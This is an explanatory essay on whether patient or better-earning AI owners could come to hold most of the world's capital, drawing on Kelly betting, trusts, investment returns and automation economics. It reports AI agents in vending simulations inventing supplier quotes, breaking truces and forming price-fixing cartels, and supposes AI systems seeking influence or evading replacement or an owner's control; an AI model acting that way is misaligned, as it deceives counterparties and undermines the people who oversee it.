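Investors who take more risk often earn more on average, but average returns do not determine who ends up with the wealth. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and each flip doubles the money bet on the side that comes up and loses the rest. An aggressive bettor who puts 90% of her money on heads and 10% on tails expects to gain 16% a flip. After six heads and four tails, the typical result of ten flips, she has about 5% of her money left. A bettor who divides her money 60 to 40 expects to gain only 4% a flip, but the same ten flips leave her 22% richer.

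The second bettor is following the Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956. The rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and therefore the long-run rate of compound growth.

Economists who studied poorly informed traders in the early 1990s suggested that aggressive investors might still thrive as a group, because a lucky few would grow fast enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley reject this argument. It works for an infinite number of investors, but in any finite group, eventually nobody is lucky enough to make up for the others. A million aggressive bettors with separate coins would keep up their 16% average for only roughly 50 flips. They would do far better if they pooled their money and divided it equally after every flip, because their luck would nearly average out and the pool would earn close to 16% each time. Many AI systems with a common purpose could pool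 their risks this way, but an ordinary investment fund does much the same for humans.

For an investor who can adjust her holdings continuously, the Kelly rule takes a simple form. Let m be the expected return on stocks above a safe asset such as government bonds, v the volatility of stocks (the typical size of their yearly ups and downs) and f the fraction of wealth in stocks. Her wealth then grows faster than the safe rate by

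f × m − f² × v² / 2

The Kelly fraction is the share of wealth, f, to hold in stocks to maximize its long-run growth rate. It equals m/v², where m is the expected excess return on stocks and v is their volatility. With an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, it is 0.05/0.04, or 125%, so an investor who follows this rule borrows an amount equal to a quarter of her wealth and puts everything into stocks.

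| Fraction of wealth in stocks | Growth above the safe rate, points a year | Years for a Kelly investor to go from 1% to 50% of combined wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 147 |
| 50% | 2 | 408 |
| 100% | 3 | about 3,700 |
| 125% (Kelly) | 3.125 | – |
| 200% | 2 | 408 |
| 250% | 0 | 147 |

The last column assumes that both investors spend the same fraction of their wealth, and it leaves out luck. Luck would typically outweigh the Kelly investor's advantage for about 180 years if the other investor keeps half their wealth in stocks, and for about 1,600 years if they keep all of it in stocks.

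### Who inherits

Trammell and Patel's claim about inheritance rests on this arithmetic. Suppose everyone has the same saving rate and investment opportunities, and at least some people invest in an approximately Kelly-like way. They write that, technicalities aside, for any fraction of the world short of all of it, the probability that those people own at least that much tends to 1 over time.

The claim is correct over the very long run, but the table suggests that it matters little between reasonably sensible investors. Avoiding stocks altogether is costly, but holding 125% in stocks rather than 100% changes growth so little that ordinary differences in spending outweigh it. If an investor keeps everything in stocks and each year spends one percentage point less of her wealth than a Kelly investor does, her wealth grows faster by almost 0.9 percentage points a year.

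The Kelly fraction would also change as Kelly investors' share of wealth grew. They cannot all borrow to buy stocks, because somebody has to lend to them. If they came to own nearly everything, stock prices would adjust until they were content to hold the market without borrowing. With volatility still at 20%, this would happen once the excess return fell from 5% to 4%. An investor with half her wealth in stocks would then fall behind them by 0.5 percentage points a year instead of 1.125.

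Nobody knows the true excess return, either. With a volatility of 20%, an estimate of the average from a hundred years of data has a typical error of about two percentage points. An investor who believes the excess return is 7% when it is actually 5% will hold 175% of her wealth in stocks, which lowers her growth by half a percentage point a year. At that rate, a rival with the correct estimate would need 919 years to go from 1% of their combined wealth to half, which helps explain why selection in Yan's model is so slow. An AI investor that relied on the same record of returns would face the same uncertainty, though it might have other sources of information.

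Trammell and Patel advise people who are not already among the richest to take unusually large risks because, although these people will probably go bust, they have no other hope of catching up. An AI system with a tiny stake and a goal of gaining influence soon might take similar risks for the same reason, and most systems that did so would lose their stake.

Patience therefore matters more than fine judgements about risk. Trammell and Patel expect the eventual owners to be investors who start with wealth, are patient, invest in a Kelly-like way, and are willing and able to commit to investing like this. The two have human families and foundations in mind, but the arithmetic would be the same for an owner that wasn't human.

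### Whether AI owners would be more patient

Mortality gives humans a reason for impatience that AI systems may lack. Trammell and Patel observe that people seem to care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they spend themselves. They cite research that attributes around half of bequests to people dying sooner than they had planned for.

An AI system might also want as many copies of something as possible. The millionth factory would then be worth as much to it as the first, so its γ would be zero. With a return of 10% and a discount rate of 2%, any owner with a γ of 0.8 or less would rather postpone spending for as long as the return lasted. Such an AI system would therefore save everything even if it discounted the future as humans do.

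In a talk about the world after AGI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that "locust-like" value systems, which maximise growth and power for their own sake, may outcompete values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering. Anyone who spends resources on beauty has fewer left to reinvest. Similarly, even if most AI systems spent freely, AI-controlled wealth would gradually concentrate in those that did not. Human wealth would also concentrate among people who spent less, so this effect favours AI only if the thriftiest AI systems save more than the thriftiest humans.

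Some AI systems may not want to accumulate wealth at all. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that unintended AI motivations may well take few resources to satisfy, and gives the example of a system that mainly wants high reward in training. Such a system could be content with very little and not seek the rest of the world's capital.

Developers may also be able to influence how far ahead a system plans. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner described training an agent to optimise one step at a time. The agent receives a reward for the immediate outcome of each action, plus an overseer's approval, which reflects the action's likely long-term effects. It gains nothing from a slow plan unless the overseer approves of the individual steps. Lindner was not discussing money, but an agent trained this way would have less reason to save for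 a distant purpose of its own. He acknowledged that the agent can still misbehave within a single step.

An AI system's situation could also make it impatient. If its developer were likely to replace it, or a government were likely to seize its assets, it would have reason to use its wealth quickly. For an owner who cares only about what happens while she keeps her wealth, a 5% yearly chance of losing everything works like adding five percentage points to her discount rate. The system would not have this reason to hurry if it expected its successors to share its aims.

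These considerations make it plausible that some AI owners would be very patient, but they do not show that AI owners would generally be more patient than humans. The argument about wealth requires only that some AI owners are more patient than humans and can keep what they save.

### Binding human owners

Humans who wanted to keep up could restrict their own spending and that of spendthrift heirs. If an heir spent half the family's wealth every 30 years, the family's wealth would grow about 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly. Trammell and Patel argue that once people can no longer rebuild their wealth from wages, a family could almost never recover from such spending.

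They therefore expect people to invest more in "commitment technology", meaning ways to bind themselves and their successors. Family trusts can already leave wealth to descendants without letting them spend it quickly. AI agents might make such commitments stricter, because committing an AI to a fixed policy may be much easier than committing a person to one.

Charitable foundations can serve the same purpose, although American law requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets a year. Trammell and Patel think this rule would become almost meaningless if returns were many times higher than 5%. A foundation would still grow quickly in that case, but at any return it would grow five percentage points a year more slowly than an equally skilled AI owner that spent nothing.

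Trusts that reinvested everything and earned the same return as AI owners would limit the AI share, as the patient humans did in the earlier example. The limit would depend on how much capital people had placed in the trusts. For example, AI systems might start with one unit of capital and humans with 99. If humans put one unit into such trusts and their other 98 grew more slowly, the trusts and the AI systems would eventually hold half of the wealth each.

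The human beneficiaries would receive nothing while the trusts reinvested everything, so they would have a strong motive to break the trusts. An AI trustee would then have to decide whether to obey them. Wei Dai identified this tension in his exchange with Christiano, arguing that an AI that defers to its user's short-term wishes will also carry out her mistakes, and so will do worse than one that plans for her long-term interests. Christiano answered that the wish he has in mind is closer to an instruction to acquire flexible influence that the user can later direct as she likes. A trustee with that instruction would save by default but would still have to release the money when she asked. If she gave it the power to refuse her for centuries, she could match the saving of any AI owner, but she couldn't take the capital back if the trustee began to pursue its own goals.

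## Whether AI-directed capital earns higher returns

A high saving rate gives AI systems no advantage over humans who save just as much. But if AI systems also earned higher returns, their wealth would outgrow even that of people who reinvest everything. How much a higher return adds to growth depends on how the owners spend. Suppose humans earn 6% and an AI system earns 8%. If both spend 2% of their wealth a year, their wealth grows by 4% and 6%, and the AI system's share of total wealth rises from 1% to half in 230 years. If both instead spend half of their income, their wealth grows by 3% and 4%, and the same shift takes 460 years.

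A growth gap opens only if AI-controlled capital earns more than human-controlled capital, including the human-controlled capital that AI systems manage. High returns on AI-directed capital are therefore not enough to produce a gap, because AI systems may be managing much of that capital on people's behalf.

Returns can also rise for all owners equally, which creates no gap between AI-directed capital and other capital. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2019) models an economy in which automation raises the demand for capital and therefore its return. In the long run the return exceeds people's discount rate by p × γ × α, where p is the yearly chance of dying, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and α is the capital share after depreciation. With a 2% chance of dying and a γ of 1, this premium is 0.6 percentage points a year when the capital share is 30%, and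 1.2 points when it is 60%. The higher premium makes wealth more concentrated, even though every owner in the model earns the same return. If AI systems owned capital in this economy, the higher return would widen the growth gap only if they saved a larger share of their income than humans did.

An investor can out-earn others by choosing better investments, by spending less on managing them, by getting into investments that are closed to others, or by taking money from the people she deals with. Some of these advantages survive better than others once the investor becomes large.

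### Choosing better investments

Suppose the world has 100 units of capital. Ten are in good projects that earn 12%, and the other ninety earn 5%. AI systems recognise the good projects and always get them first, and humans take what is left.

| Capital held by AI systems | AI return | Human return | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5.6% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 12% | 5% | 7 |
| 50 | 6.4% | 5% | 1.4 |
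| 90 | 5.8% | 5% | 0.8 |

The gap shrinks once AI systems have bought all the good projects and have to put the rest of their money into ordinary ones. But it never falls below 0.7 percentage points, so the AI share still approaches 100%. In the late stages, the human share halves about once a century.

This works only if good projects remain a tenth of all capital and humans have no other way to invest in them. If the projects belong to companies listed on a stock exchange, humans can invest by buying shares. AI buyers who recognise a good company bid up its share price until its future returns are ordinary. Anyone who already owned the shares gains from the rise, including people who hold an index fund that owns a slice of every listed company.

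There is some evidence that skill of this kind matters among humans. Fagereng and colleagues (2020) found in Norwegian administrative data that richer households earned higher returns than poorer ones, even within the same asset class. Bach and colleagues (2020) also found systematic differences in returns in Sweden, but they attributed most of them to the greater risks that richer households took. Best and Dogra (2023) suggest in *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality* that the Norwegian households may have spent time or money finding out what to invest in.

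If higher returns come from better information, an AI system that gathers information cheaply could earn returns that people would struggle to match. If they are a reward for taking risk, people can earn them too by changing what they own. Best and Dogra also cite Briggs and colleagues (2021), who concluded that many Swedes own no stocks most likely because they are too pessimistic about them. With the figures used earlier for the Kelly rule, a portfolio held entirely in stocks grows about three percentage points a year faster than one with no stocks, so an AI system would need no special talent to grow its wealth faster than someone who owns none.

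Trammell and Patel expect any advantage from private knowledge to fade. An automated version of a trading firm such as Jane Street might at first earn more than an outsider who spent the same amount on AI, because of knowledge the firm had accumulated over years. Over time, they argue, that knowledge would become less relevant or shrink to a small part of what automated investors had since learned. They compare the firm to the Knights Templar, who were big investors in their day but would probably have no advantage now. But their argument is about any particular body of knowledge, and an owner that kept learning faster than everyone else could replace each advantage as it faded.

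### The cost of managing money

Good investment management costs roughly the same whatever the size of the fortune, because a plan that suits the first million dollars can also work for the second. The cost per dollar therefore falls as the fortune grows. In Best and Dogra's example, a person who researches investments full time earns an extra five percentage points a year. That is $50 million on a billion dollars but $500 on $10,000, so a person with $10,000 would earn more from a job.

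A cost advantage therefore lasts as the AI pool grows, but it cannot exceed the costs that humans pay. Best and Dogra report that fees on equity mutual funds fell from over 2% of assets in 1980 to around 1% in 2007. An AI owner with no costs would gain one percentage point a year on a human whose fund charged 1%, and would need 460 years to go from 1% of their combined wealth to half. If the human switched to a fund that charged 0.1%, the same rise would take about 4,600 years.

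Best and Dogra's own model suggests that even a small advantage in returns can be decisive. Households in the model differ only in their initial wealth, and they divide their time between working for a wage and managing their capital. The rich manage full time and so earn more on each dollar. Eventually a small minority owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. This is similar to Becker's result, but the cause is better management instead of greater patience.

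In this model, making good returns easier to get narrows the gap in returns but leaves capital with fewer, richer owners. Suppose a full-time job pays $50,000 a year. If managing money full-time adds five percentage points to annual returns, anyone with more than $1 million would gain by quitting the job to do it. If robo-advisers and cheap funds shrink that advantage to half a point, only people with more than $10 million would gain by quitting. The model relies on returns falling as capital accumulates and on managers giving up wages. An AI system would give up no wage, but someone would have to pay for its computing, which can cost as much as a salary.

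### Investments closed to most people

Piketty attributes the high returns of the largest university endowments partly to their ability to hire better managers and partly to their wider choice of investments. Trammell and Patel think access to a wider range of investments will matter more in future, a trend they call the "privatization of returns". They calculate from Federal Reserve data that private firms' share of American corporate capital, excluding financial companies, has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today.

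They attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets such as unfinished technology. Outsiders find these hard to value, and a firm that explained its technology to the public would give some of its value away. Small investors can't afford to investigate, so they offer less for a share than a large investor who can. Such firms therefore prefer to raise money privately. Many new firms also grow fastest while still private, so most of that growth goes to founders, early employees and private investors. The public gets a little of it indirectly, for example when a listed company such as Microsoft owns part of a private one such as OpenAI.

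Extreme inequality would strengthen the trend. Firms accept the cost of listing on a stock exchange because the public has money to invest. If a few people owned nearly everything, firms would have little reason to list.

The rise from 8% to 19% in the share of capital held in private firms doesn't show how much that capital earns. Suppose private firms earned three points a year more than listed ones. An investor who owned a proportional share of every firm would then have beaten an index fund of listed firms by 0.24 points in 2000 and would beat it by 0.57 points now. An investor who held only private firms would have beaten it by three points in either year. But private firms can take only a limited amount of investment. If AI systems owned half of all corporate capital, including every private firm, their average return would exceed that of listed firms by only 1.1 points.

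AI owners would also face this barrier at first, because the advantage belongs to investors who are already large. They could get around it by founding companies and keeping the founder's share. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI might weaken the barrier for everybody, by making intangible assets easier to value or by pooling small savings. They doubt that the gap between rich and poor investors will vanish entirely, and they see no prospect of the poor ever earning higher returns than the rich. If they are right, an AI system with a tiny stake would earn lower returns than large human investors until it had grown much larger by other means.

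### Gains that somebody else loses

Much of the money that skilled traders make comes from less skilled ones. Investors together own the whole market, so their average return, weighted by wealth, is the market return. Index funds also earn that return, apart from their fees, so the investors who pick their own shares must average it too. Some of them can beat the market only if others fall short.

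Suppose AI traders own 10 units of a market worth 100, human traders own 40, and humans who hold index funds own 50. The human traders earn one percentage point a year less than the market, and the AI traders gain the whole shortfall. If everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth, the shares change as follows.

| Year | AI traders | Human traders | Human index investors | AI return above the market, in points |
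|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 4 |
| 47 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 1 |
| 139 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.25 |

The AI advantage shrinks because there are more winners to share the losses of fewer losers. The AI share approaches 50% and never passes it, since the index investors keep theirs throughout. A human trader who moves into an index fund stops her losses almost completely. (Even index funds have to trade sometimes, for instance when a company issues new shares, and a better-informed seller can then take a little from them.)

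The limit holds only if the same people keep losing. If new traders kept joining, so that people who lost a percentage point a year always held half of human wealth, the human share would fall by 0.5% a year and halve every 139 years. AI systems would eventually own almost everything, even as their return approached the market's.

Index funds don't help people negotiate individual deals. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic let 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, trade their belongings through agents built on its language model Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude first interviewed the participants about what they wanted to sell and how they liked to negotiate. Their agents then traded in four parallel markets, two using only Opus, a stronger version of Claude, and two mixing Opus with the weaker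 Haiku.

In an Anthropic marketplace experiment, Claude agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than Haiku agents, according to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. They also got better prices, and The Decoder reports that the people with weaker agents didn't realize they were getting worse deals. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) similarly found that when agents negotiate for consumers and sellers, users of less capable agents face significant financial losses against stronger ones.

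Humans owned the goods on both sides of Anthropic's market, so what the weaker agents lost went to other people. The results are relevant to AIs that own assets only if those AIs have better agents than humans do. Not all the gains came at someone's expense, because a completed sale usually leaves both parties better off. An agent that completes more sales therefore creates some of the value it collects.

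Overcharging on everyday purchases would also shift wealth slowly. If humans spend 2% of their wealth a year and AI sellers overcharge them by 5%, about 0.1% of human wealth goes to AIs each year, and the human share takes nearly 700 years to halve. A human who sold a house or a company to an AI for 5% less than it was worth would lose far more, because the loss would be 5% of the whole asset at once.

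### What AI systems have earned so far

Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, has had language models run several small businesses, some simulated and some real. *Vending-Bench* (2025) simulated a single vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed it well in its best run. In its shortest run, the model could not stock the machine, looked for a nonexistent support team, announced that it was closing the business, and then complained that it was still being charged fees.

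Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a test later in 2025 in which a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers quickly but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it only said it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes below cost and kept giving discounts, including one for Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers.

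The shop did better in a second phase with newer models, more tools and branches in New York and London. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent, which Anthropic appointed as chief executive, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80% but approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The agents still needed a lot of human help to stock the shelves and get out of bad deals, and they were easy to exploit. Futurism reports that when *Wall Street Journal* reporters tested a similar machine with a starting balance of $1,000, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

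These businesses were tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of just over $14,000 across seven vending machines, or about $2,000 a machine before costs.

A larger test began in April 2026, when Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, interviewed about 20 job applicants and set the prices, including $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. After five months a little over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about the same amount.

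The reported figures probably leave out some costs. If the balance fell by nearly $40,000 and sales brought in $20,000, the shop spent about $60,000. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. Rent and AI would account for almost all of the spending, leaving very little for stock and wages. The staff are formally employees of Andon Labs, which may be paying them separately. But part of the money presumably went into goods and fittings the shop still has. New shops also often lose money at first, so five months is a short trial.

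A cost advantage also depends on scale. Luna's AI bill was $20,000 for five months, which would come to $48,000 a year. Luna would have to manage at least $4.8 million for that to be no more than 1% of the capital under management.

Luna had trouble following its own plans over several months. It wrote an attendance policy when the shop opened, then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs prompted Luna to look up its policies and consider whether to keep the employee. Similar lapses would hurt an investor, because compounding depends on sticking to a policy for decades.

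Simulations allow a comparison with estimated human performance. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. Each model has five attempts, and its score is the average final balance. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, about 18% of that estimate. The comparison is rough because TechRepublic describes a contest between rival operators, while the human estimate is for a business without AI rivals.

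*AutoVend* (2026) compares AI agents with a fixed set of stock-control rules for managing a network of vending machines, where every restocking trip costs money. Four of the five language models tested did worse than the rules, which a human owner could apply without AI.

Some of the profit in the simulations came at other people's expense. Opus 5 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors. Across six runs of the competitive version, it paid its customers $8.54 in refunds, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds averaged only about $109 a run, or 1% of Opus 5's record balance, so refusing refunds can have added little to Opus 5's profit. The false quotes and broken truces may have added more.

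Results for other models do not settle whether misconduct raises profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 stopped deceiving others but earned less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that deception had returned in Fable 5, a later model, which also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations. Cartel profits last only while victims cannot trade elsewhere and authorities do not intervene. The managers in Opus 5's simulation answered every complaint with the same automatic message and never intervened. In a real market, an agent that engaged in such misconduct would risk fines and lose customers.

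Even large profits from a vending machine would say little about returns on capital, because the business needs little money and a lot of attention. Most of the profit is in effect a wage for the shopkeeper. An agent that doubled a few hundred dollars this way could not do the same with a billion, because a vending business can sell only so many snacks. Such earnings could still give an AI system its first capital, and the agents have clearly improved since the model that tried to close its own business. The system's returns on that capital would then depend on its skill as an investor, which shopkeeping hardly tests.

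### The growth of AI companies

The revenue of the leading AI companies has grown many times faster than the world economy, but this difference is not a growth gap, because revenue can rise while capital shrinks. For example, the revenue of Luna's shop went from nothing to $20,000 in five months, while the money behind it shrank by nearly 40%.

Revenue can grow quickly as long as somebody covers the costs, and outside investors have covered much of the cost of building AI. Suppose a company raises $10 billion from investors and spends $9 billion while tripling its yearly sales from $1 billion to $3 billion. After counting the $3 billion in sales, it has $4 billion in cash left. Whether its owners are richer depends on the value of what the $9 billion bought, which revenue growth doesn't measure. The $10 billion it raised was wealth the investors already had.

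Growth from a small base also has to slow down. If a company's sales started at one five-thousandth of world output and tripled every year while the world economy grew by 3% a year, they would exceed world output in about eight years. New companies have also grown extraordinarily fast before. Trammell and Patel note that a significant part of each year's growth comes from small firms that expand very fast, largely by taking business from established ones. Even so, the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

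The most important objection is that people own the AI companies, directly or through funds and other companies, so a rise in the value of the shares adds to human-controlled wealth. Much of the benefit may also go to people other than the shareholders. Trammell and Patel point out that the developers of a new technology have usually captured only a small part of the profit it creates. For example, most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods they carried, not to the railways' owners.

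A proper measurement would follow the same pot of AI-directed money for years, subtract every cost and any new money from outside, and compare the result with an index fund of similar risk. If luck alone typically moved an AI fund's yearly result five points above or below the index, distinguishing a true advantage of two points from chance would take about 25 years. An advantage of 20 points would be detectable in about three months. Pooling the results of a hundred AI funds could also reveal a two-point advantage in about three months, but only if luck affected each fund independently, and funds that ran on the same few models would tend to make the same mistakes.

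## Whether returns hold up as capital accumulates

When capital accumulates faster than the number of workers grows, its return usually falls for every owner, including AI systems. If returns fall by the same amount for everyone, any gap in returns stays the same, but a growth gap that comes from differences in how much owners save gets narrower. In the earlier example of an AI system that reinvests everything and a human who spends half her income, a fall in the return from 8% to 2% cuts the growth gap from four percentage points to one. Accumulation also tends to raise wages, which go to people no matter who owns the machines.

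### Substitutes and complements

Trammell and Patel explain the fall in returns using the example of hammers. The third hammer is less useful than the first two because people have only two hands. How fast the return falls depends on how well machines can substitute for workers. Suppose two economies each have L = 100 workers and a growing number of machines, K. The first produces 2KL/(K + L) and the second produces ((√K + √L)/2)².

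| Economy | Machines | Output | Return on an extra machine | Total wages | Capital's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50% |
| First | 400 | 160 | 8% | 128 | 20% |
| First | 10,000 | 198 | 0.02% | 196 | 1% |
| Second | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50% |
| Second | 400 | 225 | 37.5% | 75 | 67% |
| Second | 10,000 | 3,025 | 27.5% | 275 | 91% |

In the first economy, machines and workers are gross complements, so accumulating machines lowers capital's share. Quadrupling the machines even cuts their owners' total income, from 50 to 32. In the second economy, machines and workers are gross substitutes, so capital's share rises, and wages rise in both economies.

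Economists measure this difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms in the first economy use 0.5% more machines per worker (σ = 0.5), and firms in the second use 2% more (σ = 2). Capital and labour are gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

Wages can also keep the AI share of wealth below 100%. Suppose technology makes the economy grow by 3% a year, AI systems reinvest everything they earn, and humans save 10% of their income, including wages. While capital earns more than 3%, AI wealth grows faster than the economy, and this accumulation pushes the return down. Once the return falls to 3%, AI wealth grows only as fast as the economy, and humans keep a stable share because they continue to buy capital out of their wages.

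| Capital's share of income, after replacing worn-out machines | Final AI share of capital | Final AI share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 74% | 22% |
| 60% | 93% | 56% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% |

With today's rough division of income, very patient AI owners would therefore end up with most of the capital but less than a quarter of the income. Human wealth is protected only if people keep saving. In Becker's model, impatient households eventually stop saving, so they would own no capital but would still collect the wages.

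### The evidence on the past

Piketty holds that capital has substituted for labour in this sense for centuries. Trammell and Patel reply that the roughly constant capital share would then be a coincidence. If production needs both inputs, spending on them rises together, like spending on left and right shoes. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Trammell and Patel cite Knoblach and colleagues (2019), who reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour.

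Most innovations save labour, which also suggests that production is short of labour. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could each do a worker's job, inventors would have more reason to improve the robots, because making them 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient.

According to Trammell and Patel, Piketty's evidence is that Britain and France had relatively little capital in the mid-twentieth century, yet capital's share of income dipped instead of rising. They answer that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite Rognlie (2014), who argues that the anomaly disappears after correcting for depreciation and prices and excluding housing.

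More recent figures fit their account less well. Karabarbounis (2024) reports in *Perspectives on the Labor Share* that by 2022 labour's share of American income had fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression. He considers changes in product, labour and capital markets, as well as in technology, as possible causes, so the decline does not establish that capital has become a substitute for labour.

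Trammell and Patel's forecast does not depend on the decline, because it assumes full automation, after which adding machines no longer requires adding workers. They count an economy as fully automated when machines can make a close enough alternative to what each job produces, even if people still do some of those jobs. An alternative is close enough if customers do not shift their spending to the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful.

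### Whether labour's share can fall to zero

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share but thinks only extreme conditions would raise it to 100%. Either machines must replace workers perfectly in everything, or capital must grow without limit. Unlimited growth requires the return on an extra machine to stay above depreciation plus the reward savers demand for waiting, however many machines already exist. If the return drops below that level, accumulation stops and labour keeps some share.

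Albrecht adds that fast progress raises the hurdle. A computer chip loses value when a better one comes out, even if it still works. He suggests cutting-edge AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year. Adding 3% for impatience brings the hurdle to 33%.

In the second economy above, the return falls towards 25% but never below it. If depreciation and impatience came to 8%, owners would keep accumulating forever and labour's share would tend to zero. If they came to 33%, owners would stop at about 980 machines. Capital would then receive 76% of output, but most of that would go to replacing machines. Of the income left after replacement, workers would receive 78% and owners 22%. When depreciation is this fast, capital's share of output greatly overstates what owners can keep or reinvest, so Albrecht's objection is stronger than it appears from his own figures for the capital share.

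A weakness of the argument from obsolescence is that machines lose 20 or 30% of their value a year to obsolescence only while newer machines improve about that fast. If the improvement continues, each dollar of new investment buys a more productive machine, which raises the return as well as the hurdle. If the improvement stops, most of the obsolescence stops too, and the hurdle falls back towards 8%. Albrecht himself says the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

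A return of 33% may also be less demanding than it sounds, since it means that machines produce the equivalent of themselves in about three years. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5% after full automation, and a robot factory that could build its own copy within a year would easily exceed 33%. Sustaining such a return would be harder once factories covered much of the land, and Albrecht mentions land as one possible source of diminishing returns.

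Labour would still have some value under his other route, perfect substitution, contrary to his claim. If a machine can do a worker's job for $1,000 a year, an employer will still pay the worker up to $1,000. At that wage, five billion workers would earn $5 trillion, which is 5% of a $100 trillion economy and 0.05% of an economy a hundred times larger. So on this route too, labour's share falls to zero only if the machines multiply. Restrepo (2025) reaches this result in a model where computing power can do all economically valuable work. Output eventually becomes the sum of contributions from computing and labour, wages approach the cost of the computing that would do the same work, and labour's share converges to zero even if some tasks are kept for humans.

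According to Albrecht, Séb Krier of Google DeepMind basically agrees with him that Trammell and Patel describe a knife-edge case. Krier has also built a tool to illustrate comparative advantage, which *on comparative advantage and agi* discusses. Comparative advantage means that people can gain from trading with AI systems that are better than they are at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals in an hour, while a human can write one report or cook five meals. An hour of human cooking frees six minutes of the AI system's time, enough for ten more reports. Its owner could therefore pay the cook up to the value of ten reports an hour, far more than she could earn by writing.

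Comparative advantage can still give a worker a job, but it is only weak evidence against the prediction that labour's share of income will vanish. If there are 1,000 such AI systems for every person, wages are at most 0.01% of total income, and each additional system reduces that share.

### How fast automation has to be

Albrecht's most useful point may be that the path to full automation matters. Suppose production consists of many tasks that complement one another, and that each year machines take over a fraction m of the tasks people still do. Workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Automation reduces their share of output, but the growing number of machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

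Let g be the growth rate the economy would reach if machines did everything. In this simple model, capital's share approaches 100% only if

m ≥ (1 − σ) × g

where σ measures how easily one task can replace another. In words, automation must go fast enough to outrun the rise in wages that accumulation causes. If it goes more slowly, the scarcity of labour holds growth down to m/(1 − σ), and workers keep a share permanently.

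For example, suppose σ is 0.5, owners invest 20% of output, machines lose 5% of their value a year, and a fully automated economy produces output worth half the value of its machines each year. Such an economy would grow by 5% a year, so the threshold is 2.5%.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Years to halve the remaining tasks | Long-run growth | Labour's final share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
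| 0.5% | 139 | 1% | 40% |
| 1% | 69 | 2% | 30% |
| 2% | 35 | 4% | 10% |
| 2.5% or more | 28 or fewer | 5% | 0% |

Machines eventually do almost every task in all four rows, so even steady progress towards full automation does not guarantee that labour's share disappears. But there is no threshold if the tasks are substitutes, and the model does not cover the case where machines take over the last task.

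Slow automation today would be weak evidence about the final outcome, because the pace can change. In the example above, an economy that automated 1% of its remaining tasks a year would be well below the threshold, but AI would only need to raise that rate to 2.5% for the economy to reach it.

### Things only people can make

Some goods include human work by definition. A robot might play the violin perfectly, but its audience would not be hearing a human performer. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, examines whether such goods could keep labour's share high and gives an example in which they do. A person's satisfaction is

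10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods she consumes and L the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can give her up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most one. Even so, if L stays at 1 while K rises from 1 to 5 to 10, the share of spending that goes to human work rises from 9% to 52% to 99%. She has so many machine-made goods that more of them hardly matter to her.

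Trammell doubts that this will happen. His formula treats machine-made goods as one product that people eventually tire of, whereas inventors keep adding new ones. Coca-Cola's original recipe made up over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up under 20% today, even though nobody else can make it, because rivals kept developing other drinks. He also points out that human-made goods take up time, so people might turn down even a free concert if machines offered something much better to do that evening. Natural beaches will stay scarce as well as labour, and in some contests, such as wars, people may go on spending on machines without limit because all that matters is outdoing the other side.

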